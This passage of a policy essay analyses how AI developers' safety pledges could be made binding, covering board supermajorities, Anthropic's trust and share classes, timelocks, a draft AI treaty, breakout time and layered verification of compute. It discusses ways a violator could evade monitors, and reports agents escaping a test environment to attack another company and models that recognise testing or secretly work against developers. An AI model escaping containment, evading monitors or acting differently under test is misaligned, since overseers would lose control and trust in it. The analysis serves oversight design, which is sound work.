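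The threshold may still have had some effect. Senators had known about this manoeuvre for years before 2013, and neither majority extended the new practice to ordinary legislation. A majority that uses it has to expect its opponents to use it too when they gain control. That fear raises C, the cost of the attempt in the break-even condition. A developer's directors would have less to fear, since the people who want to keep a restriction gain little from a precedent for dropping restrictions.

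In March 2025, Germany's parliament legally loosened the debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, despite a supermajority rule. Changing the limit requires two-thirds of the members of the lower house, the Bundestag, and two-thirds of the votes in the upper house. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who were negotiating a coalition, wanted to borrow more for defence and infrastructure. They held the vote in the outgoing Bundestag, where they and the Greens together had two-thirds of the seats. In the new Bundestag, elected in February, the Alternative for Germany and the Left would together hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block an amendment.

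The German constitution keeps the old Bundestag in office until the new one meets. The outgoing members passed the amendment on 18 March, a week before the new Bundestag first met. The amendment exempted most additional defence spending from the limit, allowed a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and gave the states some room to borrow.

This was a lawful use of the amendment procedure, and many Germans thought the change overdue. But its supporters needed votes from two-thirds of one particular group, and they could choose when to hold the vote. Alarm about European security also affected several parties at once, including Christian Democrats who had campaigned on keeping the debt brake. A developer that expects control of its board to change should therefore decide in advance whether departing directors can still vote on revocation.

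### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one of the most elaborate voting structures of any AI company. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. The company therefore gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, much like the three insulated directors in the example.

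Stockholders have always had a way to override the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that a supermajority of them can amend the Trust and its powers, and describes this as a safeguard against the trustees. It says the required supermajority would grow over time, partly because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. A rising threshold is a sensible response to a power shift because it makes the Trust harder to remove as the gain from removing it grows.

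The threshold before Anthropic listed its shares is less clear. Automated summaries of the company's charter in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* put it at 85% of the voting power, up from 75% for one of two alternative procedures. The summaries disagree on whether the increase came in November 2024 or a year later. If 85% is right, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block a change.

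Even an 85% threshold may be easy to reach if a few investors own most of the shares. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this objection before the listing, suggesting that Amazon and Google might hold a large fraction of the shares. Large investors might also respond to the same commercial pressures, and a supermajority rule gives the least protection when they do.

Anthropic replaced much of this structure in 2026. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of shares for its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement filed on 26 October for its initial public offering, set out the new arrangement. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg,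 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) add details about when some of the special shares expire. The offering closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Class of share | Who holds it | What its holders can decide | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the vote on general matters | No fixed end |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | After fewer than three of the seven have remained for 90 days |
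| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board | No fixed end |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | When Class F ends |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

The earlier worry about Amazon and Google now matters much less, because Class N shares normally carry no votes. Voting power is now concentrated in the founders. Selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' votes, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

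Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If each founder favoured a change with probability 0.4, independently of the others, four or more would favour it 29% of the time. Independence is a poor assumption here, because the seven left OpenAI as a group in 2020 and have stayed together since, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They may be unusually committed to the company's mission, but if they change their minds, they may well do so together.

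According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, some of the founders' decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A holders' vote. After one founder leaves, a three-three split among the rest could therefore leave the outcome to other shareholders.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

The Trust's influence depends on its power over the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The Trust elects three directors, and stockholders elect another three in a vote where the founders hold a majority. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. So the Trust can fill three seats alone and probably needs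 the founders' cooperation to fill a fourth.

Suppose a board like this adopted a limit on training runs. If four of seven directors could lift it, the stockholders' three directors would need only the director in the disputed seat to join them. If lifting it took five votes, the Trust's three directors could block the change without that director's vote. The Trust could not guarantee that they would, because the directors it elects are free to disagree with it.

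The trustees cannot lift or keep a restriction directly, but act by choosing directors and giving advice. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management. The trustees themselves also change. Lichtenberg reported that two of the four in office in October 2026 had joined since June, and that the fifth seat was empty. A type shift among the trustees could spread to the board through the directors they choose, without any amendment to the Trust.

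On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust by acting together. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which might favour people who care about more than the share price. Requiring two groups to agree can be a strong protection. If each had a 29% chance of agreeing and they decided independently, both would agree only 8% of the time. But if employees always sided with the founders, the chance would still be 29%. The employees work for the founders, own stock in the same company and see the same internal evidence, so they are probably closer to the second case.

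A board might still get around the whole structure by reinterpreting the company's purpose, which would not require a vote to amend it. The experts HeadTopics cites think Anthropic has wide latitude to decide what benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. A board could then argue that training a larger model serves humanity, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise train one first.

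Control will shift again when the founders leave. Once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company buys back the Class F share for nothing, according to Libnanews. Class A holders will then elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Only about a third of the seats will be up for election each year, so a new majority of shareholders would need time to replace the directors it can elect.

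The Trust should be stronger at that point, because the founders will no longer hold a majority of the general vote. thezvi expects it to run Anthropic then, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Trustees free of financial pressure could still decide that a restriction is unnecessary.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI relies more on the power to appoint directors than on a voting threshold. Under its October 2025 recapitalisation, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint all the directors of the for-profit OpenAI Group and remove them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require the company to hold back a model.

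On paper this gives the Foundation more control than Anthropic's Trust, which needs the founders' consent for its fourth seat. If the company's board tried to drop a restriction, the Foundation could replace the whole board. But when the arrangement took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Directors who have voted to lift a restriction are unlikely to use their Foundation seats to dismiss the board for it, so this overlap leaves little more protection than a single board would provide.

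The Foundation also owned about a quarter of the company at the time of the recapitalisation. It therefore gains when the company's value rises, unlike the financially disinterested trustees that Anthropic describes. The money is for charitable purposes, but the Foundation may still want more of it. A surge in profits could make revocation more attractive both to the company and to the Foundation, which is supposed to restrain it.

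Separate directors for the Foundation would reduce the overlap, and a supermajority rule for revoking restrictions would give a minority of them a veto. Both protections would need to be entrenched so that the people who can amend the two organisations' governing documents could not easily remove them. If OpenAI went public, it would have to describe those amendment powers to investors in a prospectus, as Anthropic has done. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, November 2026) reported that OpenAI was not planning to go public before 2027.

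## What does a timelock add?

After seven directors vote to revoke the pledge, the developer in the example must still wait six months before training a model above the limit. The value of that wait depends on what the developer, its rivals and its regulators can do in the meantime.

### Four kinds of delay

A timelock delays a change that the bound party has already approved. A notice period delays a party's exit from an agreement, keeping that party bound until the period ends. A fixed term rules out any exit before a set date; for example, a chip's maker could lock it for two years. Technical delay is the time that a developer that ignores its limit still needs to assemble chips and train the model before it gains anything.

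A fixed term gives others less assurance as it runs out. With a two-year term, a rival can count on 24 months of restraint on the first day but only one month by the end of month 23. With a six-month notice period, the rival can always count on six more months, which is more than the fixed term offers once 18 months have passed.

A technical delay slows a developer even if it trains in secret, whereas rules about notice, timing and terms work only if the developer follows the procedure.

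### How waiting protects a restriction

Waiting makes revocation less attractive because the developer discounts later gains, as in the break-even condition. But this effect disappears if the gain grows as fast as the developer discounts it. With the monthly discount factor of 0.97 used earlier, growth of 3.1% a month is enough to offset the discounting, so discounting alone may not deter any developer in a booming market.

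A delay can also let a passing impulse fade, if the directors get a chance to reconsider. Under the example's rules, the change takes effect automatically six months after the vote, even if several directors have come to regret it. The board could instead require a second vote after the six months, again with seven in favor. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared pressure described earlier has an even chance of lifting by then, and that directors vote the same way again if it hasn't. The chance of revocation would then fall from 15.1% to just under 8%. If the pressure never lifts, the second vote makes no difference.

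Finally, a delay gives other people time to respond, but only if somebody notices the decision and has the power to act on it. If the board votes in private and says nothing, rivals and regulators can't use the six months to respond. Even if the decision is public, the delay may be too short. In the January-to-July example, the rival holds back by cancelling a chip order. If replacing those chips takes a year, six months' notice would leave the rival without them for six months after the developer resumed training.

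### Five departures from the landmine treaty

The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, or Ottawa Convention, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. A state that wants to leave must notify the other parties, the United Nations Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict on that date, it stays bound until the conflict ends.

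Within eight weeks in the summer of 2025, five European states gave notice that they would leave the treaty. No state had left since it came into force in 1999.

| State | Notice received | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025), three of the notices that the Secretary-General circulated, give these dates and the governments' reasons. The dates for Latvia and Lithuania come from Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) and from MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Estonia and Poland blamed Russia's war against Ukraine. Poland argued that hostile states might exploit restraint that they did not share. An AI developer might make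 a similar argument about a rival that has made no pledge. Finland wanted to be ready for long and large-scale warfare.

Opponents of the withdrawals had plenty of warning. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts that ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025, and that Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. At least 22 of the treaty's parties, the Red Cross and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), and 80,000 people signed a petition. The parties held their annual meeting in Geneva from 1 to 5 December, while all five notice periods were still running. Their final report expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, considered too weak. But nobody at the meeting could block a withdrawal,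 and all five took effect on schedule.

Poland used the time to prepare. In March 2025 its defence minister was allowing several months for legislation and six more for the UN procedure, according to Reuters' *Poland seeks to resume production of anti-personnel mines, minister says* (2025). The Polish arms company Belma told Reuters that it could re-equip its machinery quickly. *Poland to start producing anti-personnel mines to lay along eastern border* (Erling, 2025) reports that by mid-December, two months before Poland was free to make mines, the government had decided to start producing them and lay them along its eastern border. Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

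A developer could spend its timelock ordering chips, preparing data and hiring staff, so that it can start training on the day the limit ends. To prevent this, the pledge would have to restrict preparation as well as training.

The notice period did keep the five states bound for another six months. It may also have discouraged other states from leaving, though that would be hard to observe. It had little chance of changing these governments' minds, because they had not decided on impulse, and the war behind the threat they cited was still going on when the period ended. It was also partly luck that the Geneva meeting fell within the notice period. If the Baltic states had given notice in January, they would have been out by July, before the parties' next annual meeting. A notice period should be long enough to include at least one meeting of the people who are supposed to respond.

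The rule about armed conflict may even have encouraged states to leave early. A state that waits until an attack is imminent risks being at war when its six-month notice period ends, in which case it cannot leave until the war is over. A government that thinks it might one day want mines has a reason to leave while still at peace. An AI pledge that became irrevocable once a rival took the lead would give a developer a similar reason to revoke it while still ahead.

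### Ukraine's way around the delay

Ukraine was already at war, so the treaty's withdrawal clause barred it from leaving until the fighting ended. Its president signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but parliament passed a law on 15 July that suspended the treaty instead. According to the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), the Secretary-General received a notification on 18 July declaring the treaty suspended as of 17 July, so Ukraine claimed to be free of its obligations a day before it gave notice.

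Two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, writing in a personal capacity, defended the decision in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The lawyers accept that the outbreak of war alone would hardly qualify, because the landmine ban was written for wars. But Ukraine also cited the collapse of the security assurances it had received in the Budapest Memorandum and what it called a Russian intention to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. The lawyers add that suspension would make it easier for Ukraine to return to the treaty once the danger had passed.

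Opponents reply that Article 62 does not cover armed conflict at all (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension*, 2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) also points out that the landmine ban applies "under any circumstances". Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* warned that accepting the suspension would let other countries set their obligations aside in wartime, when civilians most need protection. Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were among the states that formally objected. Ukraine did not attend the Geneva meeting. Abramson reports that the other parties declared there that no state can suspend the treaty or its duties under it.

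Ukraine went ahead regardless, and by November 2026 it had acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including some delivered by drone, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The two Ukrainian lawyers had observed that no existing forum could issue a binding ruling on the dispute. The other parties could reject Ukraine's reading of the law, but they could not make Ukraine wait.

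A board could try to avoid a timelock by suspending the pledge instead of revoking it. For example, if revocation takes seven votes and six months, five directors might vote to suspend the pledge at once, pending a review with no end date. The rules should therefore require the same threshold and delay for any suspension as for a revocation, and let an outside arbitrator decide disputed cases.

### Twelve months to leave, no wait to amend

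*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for halting the most dangerous AI work. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods could lead to human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor runs above 10²².

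A state could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year. In a bigger departure from precedent, the state would have to spend the notice period giving up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or making them permanently inoperable, under the coalition's supervision. After leaving, it would still face what the draft calls protective actions if it appeared to be working towards superintelligence. These range from sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities.

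This deals with the problem of preparation. Poland could spend its notice period getting ready to make mines, whereas a state that followed MIRI's procedure would end the year less able to build the forbidden system than when it gave notice. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips, but refusing to surrender them would expose its intentions early and give the other states most of a year to act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may fail anyway, as they did when North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme.

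The draft contains no comparable delay for amendments. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, proposes an amendment and sends it to all parties with an explanation. The amendment takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to weaken it. Consensus does stop either country from loosening the limits alone, but if both governments came under the same pressure, perhaps from industries that wanted larger models, they could raise the limits at once, and the smaller parties would have no time to object. A 12-month wait for any amendment that loosens the restrictions would prevent this.

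An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave outsiders more power. It also required 12 months' notice to withdraw, but amendments needed every party's acceptance. A change recommended by the Executive Council would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days. So every state would have had three months to examine such a proposal and the power to stop it, but a single state could also have blocked a sensible correction. Scher and colleagues prefer a small group of decision-makers because it can respond faster.

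### Breakout time

A notice period doesn't protect anyone from a state that cheats. That protection depends on breakout time, the interval between starting a violation and obtaining the forbidden system. Arms controllers use the term mostly for nuclear weapons. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran wanted to keep the country at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, so that inspectors would have time to discover a violation and governments would have time to respond. A restriction is safe against cheating only if breakout takes longer than detection and response combined.

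For AI, one part of breakout time is easy to estimate by dividing the computation the forbidden model needs by the speed of the violator's chips. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The earlier version rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. If chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice (an illustrative figure), a hidden cluster of 16 would need five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and one of 1,000 would need 29 days. Finding and monitoring chips can therefore greatly lengthen breakout time.

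Research restrictions also lengthen the time a violator needs. If someone discovered a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation, 1,000 chips would need 15 days instead of 29. This is one reason the draft bans research into more efficient training methods and more efficient chips. A violator also has less left to do if it starts with a model just below the limit, and it can use that model to speed up its own research. Lowering the limit, or deleting the most capable existing models, would force it to start further back.

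But crossing the 10²⁴ limit would not by itself produce a superintelligent system. Developers have already trained models beyond it, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times that much computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would require. They chose a cautious figure because setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Because of this uncertainty, estimates of breakout time will be much rougher for AI than for uranium, so a safe margin will have to be larger.

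### Does faster research make a fixed delay worthless?

One objection to timelocks in AI is that the field now advances much further in six months than it used to. A six-month delay would therefore give defenders less time relative to the pace of progress, and the bound party would lose more by waiting.

One way to measure the change is by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. At one doubling every four months, a six-month timelock covers one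 and a half doublings, or growth of about 2.8 times. At the 196-day rate, it would have covered slightly less than one doubling.

These figures are uncertain. In March 2026, METR published a correction that reduced the results for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and the newest models are at or beyond that point. Also, a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily make AI research twice as fast or halve the time needed to train its successor.

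Faster research would not shorten a six-month timelock, so a parliament would still have six months to pass a law, or a court to hear a case. It would shorten the technical delay that follows. Suppose a developer needs six months to train its model after the timelock ends. Outsiders then have a year between the vote and the finished model. If faster research cuts training to three months, they have nine months, and the timelock accounts for two-thirds of the warning instead of half. In a secret breach, where there is no timelock, the warning falls from six months to three. Faster research therefore shortens breakout time more than it weakens a formal delay, which agrees with Gan's result that a pause becomes harder to monitor as computing power grows.

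Defenders may still need a longer timelock to replace the technical delay they have lost, and they may need to do more during it. For example, a regulator that could once have spent six months studying today's models might now have to prepare for much more capable ones. Faster research also helps defenders who respond by resuming their own AI work, unless they gave up the necessary chips when they joined the agreement.

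The objection is right that the bound party may lose more by waiting. If rapid progress made the developer discount a later gain by 6% a month instead of 3%, a six-month wait would take 31% off the gain instead of 17%. That strengthens the deterrent against formal revocation, but it also makes it more attractive to avoid the timelock, for example through secret training or a convenient reinterpretation of the restriction. And if the restriction was a mistake, each month of keeping it does the developer more harm. A long timelock therefore needs good monitoring and a trustworthy arbitrator, or the developer will get around it.

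### Emergency exemptions

Most people would want some way to act faster in a real emergency. If a limit turned out to block urgent work on a defence against a cyberattack, waiting six months could do serious harm. Ukraine's conduct also suggests that a party that fears for its survival will not wait if the procedure gives it no lawful way to leave.

But if an exemption skips the delay, the board can easily use it instead of the ordinary procedure. Suppose five of the nine directors can declare an emergency and lift the limit at once. Under the shared pressure described earlier, the chance of getting those five votes is 27.5%, compared with 15.1% for a formal revocation, and nobody would have six months to respond. The board could easily declare a rival's release an emergency, and such a release is also the event most likely to make it want to drop the pledge. In 2022, an attacker used an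 emergency voting procedure to rob Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project.

The earlier MIRI-linked draft has a more careful procedure for urgent changes. The head of its proposed agency could immediately change the computing limits or the boundaries of banned research if inaction posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is a sensible way to tighten a restriction, because an unnecessary limit does little harm if the Council lifts it a month later. A timelock should not delay tightening, especially if progress is fast.

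Expiry is a much weaker safeguard when an emergency measure loosens a restriction. On the estimate above, 1,000 chips could complete a training run at the draft's limit in 29 days. If the exemption expired on day 30, the developer would still have the model and what it had learned from training it. The draft does not expressly confine the agency head's emergency power to tightening restrictions. It separately lets the Council authorise training above the limit by a two-thirds vote, for activities the agency head considers safe, again with no minimum wait.

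A developer's emergency clause could require at least the seven votes needed for revocation, plus the agreement of an outside body that gains nothing from the larger model. It could permit only the work that the emergency requires and require the developer to publish its reasons immediately. The outside body could also hold the resulting model until the ordinary six months had passed, releasing it only for the approved purpose. The monitors would have to keep watching throughout, because a developer could use permission to train one large model as cover for training another.

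## How much does another monitor add?

The two outside monitors in the example deter the developer from a breach worth 100, but not from one worth 200. A third monitor could help, but how much depends on what it watches and what happens after it reports a breach.

### Detection and false alarms

A breach escapes notice only if every monitor misses it. If monitor i detects a breach with probability dᵢ, it misses one with probability 1 − dᵢ. When the monitors miss things for unrelated reasons, the chance that they all miss is the product of those terms, so the combined probability of detection is

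d = 1 − ∏(1 − dᵢ).

The same formula applies to false alarms if dᵢ is replaced with each monitor's chance of raising one. Suppose, for illustration, that each monitor detects half of all breaches and raises a false alarm in 5% of years without a breach. The last column below uses the earlier break-even condition, with a six-month wait, a cost of 10 and a penalty of 40.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Breaches detected | Quiet years with a false alarm | Largest gain that the rule deters |
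|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 50% | 5% | 72 |
| Either of two | 75% | 9.8% | 192 |
| Any of three | 87.5% | 14.3% | 432 |
| Two of three must agree | 50% | 0.7% | 72 |

Each additional monitor halves the developer's chance of escaping detection, so the gain needed to make a breach worthwhile more than doubles each time. This is true even of the third monitor, which adds only 12.5 percentage points of detection, compared with 25 for the second. Three monitors would easily deter the breach worth 200.

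Adding monitors also adds false alarms. Three monitors will raise at least one false alarm in 54% of five-year periods without a breach. If each alarm stops a lawful training run, directors who dislike the pledge will soon have a good argument against the monitoring.

Requiring two of the three monitors to agree lowers the detection rate to that of a single monitor, but it nearly eliminates false alarms, which makes an alarm much more credible. If the developer breaches its pledge in one year out of 50 (again illustrative), an alarm from any of the three is genuine only 11% of the time, compared with 58% when two agree. An 11% chance of a breach might justify an inspection, but hardly a long shutdown.

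All these figures assume that the monitors fail for unrelated reasons. A second monitor that reads the same power meter as the first adds little, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that redundant safeguards can even make a system less safe.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research institute, describes six layers of verification that states could use to check one another's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. The layers are meant to draw on different evidence, and each could in principle be sufficient on its own.

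| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Flawed or sabotaged chips | No |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware | No |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use, compared with the declared work | Imprecise readings and faked workloads | No |
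| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate disclosures by staff | A few loyal accomplices may stay silent | Largely |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices may lie well | Largely |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Counterintelligence | In use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some could fail for the same reason. The three technical layers all need hardware and software that the inspecting side can trust, and taps and sensors also need secure computers to analyse their data. A hidden flaw in a shared component could compromise more than one of these layers. The other three layers rely heavily on people who know about the breach. A government that confines its project to a small, closely watched group makes whistleblowers less likely, leaves fewer people to interview and gives foreign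 spies fewer possible sources. Six layers may therefore provide less protection than six unrelated monitors would.

On the other hand, the layers can reinforce one another. Tampering with a chip requires engineers, any of whom might disclose it. One of the paper's interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing design.

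The technical layers need the most work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until they have had substantial further research and testing. Security features in chips have a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Precise measurement with taps or sensors might require one device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

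Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, and a large project has many potential informants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini credits 1,254. To protect informants, a developer could send its relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the monitors control. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer cannot tell who reported something. These programmes will become less effective if AI systems take over the work and fewer people need to know about it.

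The number of monitors matters less than where they look. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- checking that the work a developer declares is what it really did
- checking that this work obeys the rules
- checking that known data centres do nothing undeclared
- checking that no hidden data centres exist.

A violator will choose the method that monitors are least likely to detect, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part. Suppose three monitors watch known data centres and detect 87.5% of breaches there, while one searches for hidden sites and finds half of them. A developer that could train at either would use a hidden site, so the overall chance of detection would be 50%. A fourth monitor at the known sites would not change that, but adding it to the search would raise overall detection to 75%. A hidden data centre costs more than a known one,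 so the search can be somewhat less effective than the monitoring of known sites before violators prefer to use hidden ones.

### Monitoring research

Research is harder to observe than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could check compliance with limits like those in MIRI's draft agreement, of which Scher was the first author. He cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. A cluster that small would fall below the draft's 16-chip monitoring threshold, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every one. Testing whether an idea works in a large model takes more chips, which makes the research easier to detect.

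Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight concern covert projects, 12 concern organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five check what declared chips are doing. The other three aim to prevent the development or spread of dangerous models and methods. He acknowledges that five of the 28, including training researchers in the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

The five chip checks would examine training methods, training data, the content of requests to running models, patterns of chip use and which models the chips can run. All five cover only monitored chips, so none would detect a secret data centre. Many of the checks on declared organisations have a similar weakness, because reviews of code and records cover only what the organisation keeps on systems open to inspection. Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions attest that no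 forbidden research is under way. This would take few resources, but the employees would be a poor substitute for five separate monitors if the same managers could deceive or pressure them all.

Other mechanisms use evidence from outside the organisation's records. Whistleblowers, intelligence services and international search warrants might uncover a secret project. Tests of finished models might reveal an improvement that the declared research cannot explain. But inspectors need access to the model, and some models now recognise when somebody is testing them. An unexplained improvement would therefore justify an investigation but not prove a breach.

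Scher rates whistleblowing, interviews, traditional intelligence work and staff attestations as straightforward to introduce, but says the chip checks need significant research. Baker and colleagues also found this, though Scher draws on their paper, so the two findings are not fully independent. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A partial answer is to review the code of every large training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A covert group might develop a new method on its own small cluster, but it would risk exposure if it borrowed a large monitored cluster to run that method.

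### How monitoring could become harder

The same monitors may detect less in a few years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later want to. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely. The risk depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, so a violator could have enough for a large training run even if governments tracked the great majority.

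New training methods could make small clusters more useful. Distributed training splits a run across several sites, each of which might be small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett also cites estimates that more efficient algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The hidden cluster of 16 chips considered earlier needed five years to reach the draft treaty's limit. After one year of progress at the slower rate, it could produce an equally capable model in 20 months, and at the faster rate, in one month.

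The monitors' task changes again once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or help to build one that could. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few, so monitors would have to watch small clusters everywhere. They could not rely on a promise to delete the model either, because nobody can yet prove that no copies remain. Barnett considers both the creation of such a model and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. But he thinks governments could recover if violators found ways to fool chip monitoring. At worst, governments could switch the chips off, at great economic cost, and let inspectors from rival states confirm it.

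Barnett therefore wants governments to track chips now, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and develop better ways to monitor chips. He works at MIRI, which favours a halt, and he concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. Some developments could also make monitoring easier. AI systems might review code or inspect a developer's secrets and then have their memories wiped, which is impossible with human auditors. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI researchers would raise fewer legal and moral objections if the researchers were AI systems. These benefits depend on tools that nobody has built yet, while chips and efficient algorithms are already spreading.

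A developer writing a pledge could let its monitors review the computation limit each year and lower it as algorithms improve. Otherwise the limit will permit increasingly capable models, even if the monitors catch every run that exceeds it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside evaluators had often tested only finished models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught this failure, because it arose much earlier in development.

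On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and giving them offices, access badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, had begun receiving this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, including Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting models that secretly work against their developers.

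| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Material on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Only authorised employees chosen by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can have limited categories of information removed | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published |
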